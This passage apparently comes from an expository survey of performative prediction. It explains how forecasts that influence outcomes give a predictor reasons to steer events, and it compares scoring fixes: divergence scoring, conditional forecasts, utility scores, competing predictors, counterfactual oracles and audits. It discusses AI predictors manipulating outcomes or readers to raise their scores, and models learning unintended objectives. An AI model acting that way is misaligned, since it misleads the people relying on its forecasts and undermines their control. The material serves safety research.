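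### Which fixed point the predictor reaches

When f has several fixed points, the starting point usually determines which one the predictor reaches. In the bank example, the dividing line is 60% for both small gradient steps and repeated maximisation.

When the predictor learns from single outcomes, chance also affects where its forecast moves. Suppose the newspaper's forecast is 58%, the learning rate is 0.02, and the predictor learns from one bank at a time, with the same influence function for every bank. Two bank runs in a row, which have a probability of about one third, raise the forecast to about 61%. From there, the average step moves the forecast towards 90%.

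Treutlein and Hudson still think a predictor that treats its influence as fixed has an advantage over one that maximises its score, like the expert who prints 100% in the bank example. The first kind does not choose among fixed points to further any goal, which they consider safer if the goal might conflict with people's interests. They recommend the approach for questions with a single, safe fixed point, or where a fixed point reached at random would probably be safe, but the bank example meets neither condition.

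They also warn that searching for a fixed point can make the world worse. They most prefer a predictor that answers only questions about things it cannot influence.

### Whether training produces such a predictor

Training a predictor without accounting for its influence does not guarantee that it will ignore that influence. Suppose a developer trains a model only on historical events, which its reports cannot affect. On these events f is constant, so a model that maximises S(p, f(p)) gives the same reports as one that treats f(p) as fixed, and the developer cannot tell from the training data which one they have. If the developer then publishes the model's forecasts and they acquire an influence of 0.25, the maximising model reports 0.65 and the other reports 0.60.

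Treutlein and Hudson argue that a model trained on historical data may never learn to steer outcomes, because steering brings no advantage on such data. The model may still learn enough to predict how people will react to its forecasts, and it would then report a fixed point. Honest behaviour is therefore plausible, but the training does not discourage steering either.

Training on live events does provide such a reason, since the average gradient pulls a report of 0.65 back towards 0.60. However, this corrects the model's reports only on questions in the training set. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that a model can learn a different objective from the one its training rewarded and pursue it on new questions. Hubinger and colleagues raised this concern in 2019.

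Developers can also reintroduce the incentive by accident when an outer process selects among learning algorithms, as Krueger and colleagues showed in 2020. If a developer tries many training settings and keeps the one with the highest total score on live events, the selection favours whatever raises S(p, f(p)), even if each training run stops the gradient.

The strength of this selection depends on the influence. Suppose the developer compares two models on separate sets of independent live events, each with p* = 0.6, under the Brier rule. With an influence of 0.25, a model that reports 0.65 has an expected advantage of 0.00125 per event over the honest one. Each model would have to forecast about 20,000 events for this advantage to equal one standard error of the measured difference. With an influence of 0.8, a model that reports 1 has an expected advantage of 0.16 per event, and four events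 per model are enough.

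## Changing what is scored

A developer may not be able to tell whether training has produced a predictor that ignores its influence on the outcome. The principal can instead assume that the predictor will use that influence to maximise its expected score, and design the score so that the report with the highest expected score is also accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues' impossibility result rules this out only when the principal scores one report against one outcome. The principal can avoid this result by collecting more outcomes, asking a different question, adding a second predictor or hiding some of the forecasts.

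### Rewarding accuracy alone

The expected score S(p, f(p)) is the outcome value G(f(p)) minus the penalty D(p, f(p)), and only the outcome value gives the predictor a reason to steer the outcome. Boeken and colleagues propose removing the outcome value, so that the predictor's expected score becomes −D(p, f(p)). Under a strictly proper rule, this new score is zero at every fixed point and negative everywhere else, so if fixed points exist, they are exactly the best reports.

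The principal does not know f(p), so it cannot calculate the divergence directly. Under the Brier rule, however, the divergence is (f(p) − p)², and two independent outcomes of the same forecast are enough to estimate it without bias. If y₁ and y₂ are the outcomes, coded as 1 or 0, the predictor receives

−(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p).

Each bracket averages f(p) − p. Because the outcomes are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, so the expected score is −(f(p) − p)².

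A predictor that reports 0.65 loses 0.1225 if the event happens both times, loses 0.4225 if it happens neither time, and gains 0.2275 if it happens once. In the running example, where p* = 0.6 and the influence is 0.25, this report makes the event's probability 0.6125, so the expected loss is about 0.0014. The honest report of 0.60 has an expected loss of zero.

For n outcomes, Boeken and colleagues estimate the divergence as

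(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1),

where p̂ is the share of cases in which the event happened. With n = 2, this multiplies out to (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p). The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in p̂. A principal who left it out and simply compared the report with the observed frequency would impose an expected penalty of (f(p) − p)² + f(p)(1 − f(p))/n. The incentive to make the event more predictable would then return at 1/n of its original strength. In the running example, the best report would be about 0.624 with two outcomes and 0.604 with ten.

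Correlation between the outcomes has a similar effect. If y₁ and y₂ have a fixed correlation ρ, the expected loss under the two-outcome formula is (f(p) − p)² + ρf(p)(1 − f(p)). A correlation of 0.1 moves the best report to 0.604 again. At a correlation of 1, the two outcomes are always the same and the formula becomes the Brier rule. The formula therefore cannot be used for one-off events, such as a particular election, which have only one outcome.

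The outcomes also have to be independent given what the predictor knows. Suppose it forecasts runs on two banks and is unsure about the state of the economy, which affects both. The outcomes are then correlated from the predictor's point of view, and it can gain from a report that makes the economy matter less.

A second outcome helps because it allows the expected score of a report p to be a curved function of the true probability q. With one outcome, that function is a straight line, so a rule that gave all honest reports the same expected score would also have to score all reports between 0 and 1 alike. With two outcomes, it can be a parabola such as −(q − p)², which is zero at q = p and negative everywhere else.

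In the discussion of the 2022 online post on this problem, a reader asked about a "skill-free" scoring rule, whose best expected score is the same for every belief. The reader suspected that such a rule would either stop rewarding true beliefs or have to score forecasts in batches. Both suspicions were right, since the single-outcome version rewards nothing and divergence scoring is a batch version that works.

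Divergence scoring also removes the predictor's preference among fixed points. In the bank-run example, an expert paid this way would have an expected score of zero for printing 10%, 60% or 90%, and a negative one for printing 100%. The expert would no longer gain from the bank's failure, but would have no reason to prefer the forecast that probably saves it.

The method also works when f has jumps. In the earlier example where a forecast of 0.8 or more raises an event's probability from 0.6 to 0.7, the Brier rule leads the predictor to report 0.8, while divergence scoring leads it to report 0.6. In the Covid-19 example, where no forecast is correct, the predictor reports 0.5, which has the smallest possible error.

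Boeken and colleagues give a similar unbiased estimator for quantities such as prices. The logarithmic rule has no exact correction, because the expected value of any score based on n outcomes is a polynomial in the event's probability, and this rule's honest-score function is not a polynomial. The principal can still put the observed frequency into the formula, which gives a bias that shrinks as n grows.

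The estimates are also noisy. In the running example, the score for one pair of outcomes has a standard deviation of about 0.24, roughly 170 times the expected loss from reporting 0.65. Noise does not change which report has the highest expected score, but a system that learned only from these scores would need about 29,000 pairs before the standard error of the average score fell to the size of that loss.

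### Forecasts for each possible response

If people react to a forecast by making a decision that the principal can observe, the principal can ask for a separate forecast for each possible decision. In the Covid-19 example, the correct forecasts are 0 with distancing and 1 without it, whatever the government does after reading them.

Boeken and colleagues prove that if the principal knows only which factors affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor who asks how lunch would turn out at each nearby restaurant but does not specify the dish. The forecaster can still lead the professor to order something cheap by predicting a disappointing meal. A bank run is harder still because the response consists of thousands of withdrawals,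 and a forecast conditional on their number would almost restate the outcome.

Conditional forecasts also create a new incentive to mislead, as in the earlier example from Othman and Sandholm. Suppose the two actions are a television campaign with a 50% chance of reaching a company's sales target and a mail campaign with a 25% chance. The company always runs the campaign with the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports 25% for mail but falsely reports 20% for television, the company runs the mail campaign, and the expected Brier score rises from −0.25 to about −0.19. The logarithmic rule creates the same incentive, since the false forecast raises the expected score from about −0.69 to about −0.56.

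Othman and Sandholm proved that when a single forecaster advises a decision maker who always takes the option that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule guarantees both the best decision and a true forecast for it. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike. An asymmetric rule can succeed if the principal knows which outcome is better. For example, the company could add a bonus of 1 to the Brier score whenever it reaches the target. The honest forecaster then expects a score of 0.25 and the dishonest one about 0.06.

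In the company's case, the dishonest forecaster still gives an honest forecast for the campaign that the company runs. Boeken and colleagues show that a forecaster can sometimes gain by misreporting that forecast too. Suppose the company runs the mail campaign only if the forecast for television is at most 40% and the forecast for mail is at least 40%. With honest forecasts, the company chooses television and the forecaster's expected score is −0.25. Forecasting 40% for both leads the company to choose mail and raises the expected score to −0.21, although the forecast for mail is 15 percentage points too high.

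Their impossibility theorem generalises this case. It assumes that the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision, and that the decision maker either reacts deterministically or gives every option a positive probability whatever the forecast. The theorem then applies to any scoring rule for which there are two distributions P₀ and P₁ and a false report F with

S(P₀, P₀) < S(F, P₁) < S(P₁, P₁).

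Under some scoring rules, a wrong forecast of an easily predicted outcome can score better than a correct forecast of a less predictable one. For any such rule, a decision maker could react to forecasts in a way that makes it optimal to give a wrong forecast for an option they may take. The Brier rule is an example. If the true probability is P₀ = 0.5, a correct forecast has an expected score of −0.25. If the true probability is P₁ = 0.25, the wrong forecast F = 0.4 has an expected score of −0.21, and a correct forecast has one of about −0.19.

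The proof uses a decision maker who favours the more predictable option only if the forecast for it is exactly F. Few people would react to a forecast of exactly 40% but not to one of 39.9%. Oesterheld and colleagues' proof is more relevant to ordinary reactions because it needs only a linear f.

Smooth reactions do not solve the problem, however. Suppose the company runs the television campaign with a probability of 0.5 plus the television forecast minus the mail forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the company has a 75% chance of choosing television, and the expected Brier score is about −0.234. The forecasts that maximize the expected score are 45.3% for television and 32.8% for mail. They reduce the chance of television to 62.5% and raise the expected score to about −0.230. As with single forecasts, the gain from a small misreport exceeds the penalty.

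If the company chooses between the campaigns at random, it can remove this incentive by dividing the score by the probability of choosing the campaign it ran, a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2011. For example, if that probability was one quarter, the company multiplies the score by four. On average, the forecaster then receives the sum of the Brier scores for both campaigns, regardless of how likely the company was to choose each one. Honest forecasts have an expected total of −0.4375, and any misreport lowers it.

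The company must know these probabilities, and none of them can be zero. Hudson objects that people often cannot commit to taking very bad actions at random, and may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices. Very small probabilities also require a lot of training data, because a predictor rarely sees the outcomes of actions the decision maker rarely takes.

### Paying the forecaster by results

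The decision maker can also score the forecaster by how well the decision turns out. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed such a utility score in 2020. If reaching the sales target is worth 1 to the company and missing it is worth 0, the forecaster receives the same values as its score. Its expected score is 0.5 if the company runs the television campaign and 0.25 if the company runs the mail campaign, so the forecaster has an incentive to help the company make the better choice.

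However, the utility score gives the forecaster no reason to be accurate. Forecasts of 50% and 25% lead to the same decision as forecasts of 90% and 10%, and so to the same payment. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small strictly proper score for the option taken. They scale both utility and the added score to between 0 and 1, then multiply the added score by a number Δ smaller than the gap in expected utility between any two options. The added score can then change the payment by at most Δ, so the forecaster cannot gain by causing a worse decision.

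For the two campaigns the gap is 0.25, so Δ could be 0.2. If the company adds 0.2 times one minus the squared error, honest forecasts earn an expected 0.65. Steering the company towards mail earns about 0.41, and forecasting 60% for television instead of 50% lowers the expected payment by 0.002. With a multiplier of 10, the forecaster would again prefer mail, because the expected payment would be 8.375 for mail and 8 for television.

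The company needs to know the smallest gap without knowing the forecasts that determine it. Boeken and colleagues suggest that this is plausible for high-risk, high-reward decisions, such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. When options are nearly equal in value, Δ has to be tiny, which makes the reward for accuracy tiny too.

The decision maker must also write down its utility function. Hudson regards this as a serious obstacle in general environments and adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or whether it reports its satisfaction honestly. A forecaster rewarded according to reported satisfaction benefits from outcomes that raise the report, whether or not they help the decision maker.

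### Predictors that compete

Hudson's own proposal, which appeared at an AAAI artificial-intelligence conference in 2025, needs no utility function. Several predictors forecast the outcome of each option, and each receives its own strictly proper score minus the average score of the others. With two predictors that report p₁ and p₂ for the option taken, and a true distribution q, the expected score of the predictor that reports p₁ is

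S(p₁, q) − S(p₂, q) = D(p₂, q) − D(p₁, q).

Both scores include the outcome value G(q), so it cancels. Only accuracy matters, as in divergence scoring, but here the principal needs a second predictor instead of a second outcome.

The principal also needs a way to choose an option when the predictors disagree. Hudson's main decision rule uses the most favourable forecast for each option. Suppose one predictor gives television a 20% chance while its rival reports honestly. The company still runs the television campaign, and the dishonest predictor's expected score is 0.09 below its rival's. If the dishonest predictor instead exaggerates the chance under mail to 60%, the company runs the mail campaign, and its expected score is about 0.12 below its rival's.

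Hudson assumes that all predictors know the true distributions and reach an equilibrium, in which none can gain by changing only its own forecasts. With at least two predictors, the principal then takes its preferred option in every equilibrium, and every predictor reports that option's true distribution.

The proof starts from the fact that every predictor has an expected score of zero in equilibrium. Suppose a predictor exaggerated the value of an inferior option and the principal took it. A rival could then report the truth about that option without changing the decision and get a positive expected score. If instead a predictor understated the value of the best option, a rival could get a positive expected score by telling the truth about it, which would lead the principal to take it. Neither situation can therefore be an equilibrium.

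Forecasts for options the principal does not take can still be wrong, but only within limits. Suppose a predictor scored by the logarithmic rule gives the mail campaign no chance of success. Its rival could claim 51% for mail, the company would run that campaign, and the first predictor would have an infinite expected penalty.

Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum scoring can give this guarantee. The decision rule is more flexible. With two predictors, a principal that maximises expected utility can average the forecasts. With three or more, a single honest predictor may not be able to move the average far enough to correct the others. A rule that always picks an option on which the predictors disagree makes honesty strictly optimal for every option, but the slightest error in a forecast can then lead to an arbitrary decision.

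The assumption that all predictors know the truth matters because, without it, a predictor can gain by steering the principal towards options that its rival understands badly. Suppose both predictors know that television gives a 50% chance, but only one knows that mail gives 48%, and its rival believes mail gives 30%. If the informed predictor claims 51% for mail, the company runs the mail campaign and the predictor expects to outscore its rival by about 0.03. If the company had chosen television, the two would have tied. Hudson leaves the case where predictors have different information to future theoretical work.

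Hudson tested the method in a small simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The principal chose actions with higher predicted utility more often, and training included the gradient through this choice, so the models could learn to influence it. Models trained on their own scores became the most accurate about the actions the principal took, but their accuracy across all actions soon fell sharply, and the principal's utility stopped rising. Models trained to outscore a second set of predictions grew more accurate across all actions, and the principal's utility kept rising.

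In one version, the second set of predictions was identical to the first, and training worked much like a stop-gradient because the influence term multiplies the difference between the two predictors' stakes, which is zero when their predictions are the same. In another version, random changes within a single model produced two different sets of predictions. This version removed steering that a model had already learned, faster and more completely than a stop-gradient did.

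Hudson's theorems concern conditional forecasts, but competition can also help when the principal wants a single figure. Suppose a newspaper prints the average p̂ of two experts' forecasts of a bank run, and each expert receives its Brier score minus the other's. The expert who reports p₁ has an expected score of

2(p₂ − p₁)(p̂ − f(p̂)).

The expert with the lower forecast wins if the printed average is too high and loses if it is too low. In the linear influence model with α below 1, the formula becomes (1 − α)((p₂ − p*)² − (p₁ − p*)²), so each expert does best by reporting the fixed point p*, whatever the other reports. The two scores always sum to zero, so the experts cannot both gain by agreeing to lie.

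In the bank-run example, an expert who reports 10% expects to outscore a rival who reports any other figure. If the rival reports 90%, the newspaper prints the average, 50%. The probability of a run is then 47.6%, which is closer to 10% than to 90%. Competition favours 10% only because the unstable fixed point is at 60%, above the average of 10% and any other forecast. If that point were at 40%, competition would favour 90% for the same reason, and the bank would probably fail.

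Printing the average is important when influence is strong. Suppose p* = 0.6, the influence is 0.8, and the newspaper prints only one expert's forecast. That expert could report 100% and raise the probability to 92%. The expert's error would then be 8 percentage points, while a rival who had reported 60% would be off by 32.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

A principal can also choose to score only forecasts that had no influence on the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, describe a counterfactual oracle that works this way. In randomly chosen cases, an automatic system shuts the oracle down before anyone reads its answer, and the principal later scores the answer against what happened. In all other cases, people read the answer, but the oracle receives no score.

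If the oracle's answer is hidden with probability h and scored only when hidden, its expected score is h·S(p, q₀), where q₀ is the event's probability when nobody reads the answer. Since q₀ does not depend on p, any strictly proper rule makes p = q₀ the only best report. The oracle therefore gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

A counterfactual oracle's answer is usually not self-consistent. In Heitzig's start-up example, the chance of success is 0.4 if the founder receives no forecast, and the fixed points are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The oracle reports 0.4, which becomes wrong once she reads it. *Contest*, an online post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask such an oracle, warns that the answer may mean nothing to its readers because it describes a world they do not live in.

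Sometimes the user needs to know what would happen without a forecast. In the Covid-19 example, many infections are certain if the government receives no forecast, so the oracle reports a 100% probability of them. The government then imposes distancing, which makes the forecast wrong, but the government has learned what would have happened without a warning.

Hiding answers means that the principal must sometimes go without a forecast it wanted. The oracle must also have no advance information about which answers the system will hide, because it has no incentive to be accurate about the ones the system will show. *Contest* adds that the oracle should optimize only its score in the current episode, so that it has no incentive for manipulation over a longer period.

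*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, another online post, warns that the safety of the design depends on the exact counterfactual, how the model represents it, and interactions between several oracles. For instance, suppose two oracles answer the same question and people read only one of the answers. The hidden answer doesn't affect the outcome, but the published one still does.

Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design keeps the answer public but limits how much information it can carry, according to the summary in *Oracle paper*. An oracle limited to a short list of answers has fewer ways to influence its readers, but it may still choose the answer that makes the outcome easier to predict.

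Chan's audits also compare the report with the probability that held before the forecast. For example, Chan suggests requiring a financial institution to hand over documents that show whether it misreported an economic figure. If the principal adds audits to the Brier rule in the running example, the best report falls from 0.605 to 0.601 when the expected penalty rises from 4.5 to 24.5 times the report's squared distance from p*.

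The predictor can also understate likely events. This happens in Chan's second model, where extreme forecasts pull the probability towards one half, so a moderate forecast leaves likely events more predictable. The Brier rule stays closer to the target than the logarithmic rule in that model, but neither rule is always closer in the linear model. A principal who does not know how people react to forecasts therefore cannot tell which rule needs less auditing.

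Under Chan's alternative of a fixed salary and an audit penalty, an auditor may find a false forecast as plausible as the true one. Divergence scoring avoids this problem for repeated events. It amounts to a fixed salary minus an estimate of (f(p) − p)², which the auditor can calculate from the reports and outcomes alone. However, it compares the report with the probability after publication, rather than the probability before publication that Chan's audit uses.

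### What the principal must know or observe

| Method | What the principal needs | What the best report gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence scoring | At least two independent outcomes of the same forecast | The probability after publication |
| Dividing by the option's probability | The probability of taking each option, none of them zero | The outcome of every option |
| Utility score plus a small proper score | Its own utility function and the smallest gap between options | The outcome of the best option |
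| Competition on conditional forecasts | A second predictor with the same information | The outcome of the best option |
| Scoring only unread forecasts | Outcomes in cases where nobody read the forecast | The probability with no forecast |
| Fixed salary with audits | Evidence of the probability before the forecast | The probability with no forecast |

The three methods that use conditional forecasts also need a list of options detailed enough to capture the forecast's whole effect. None of the six methods requires the principal to know f, whereas the bonus of αp(1 − p) works only if the principal knows how strongly the forecast influences the outcome.

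The best method therefore depends on the kind of event. A school system that predicts the same dropout risk for many students sees many outcomes for the same forecast, so it can use divergence scoring if those outcomes are close to independent. A patient deciding on a risky operation will see only one outcome, but may be able to say how much better success is than failure.

A newspaper that forecasts a run on a single bank has no second independent outcome and no decision of its own to make. It could print the average of two competing experts' forecasts, if both understand how depositors react. Or it could withhold some forecasts and score only those, but then the forecasts it printed would give the risk of a run if depositors had not read them.
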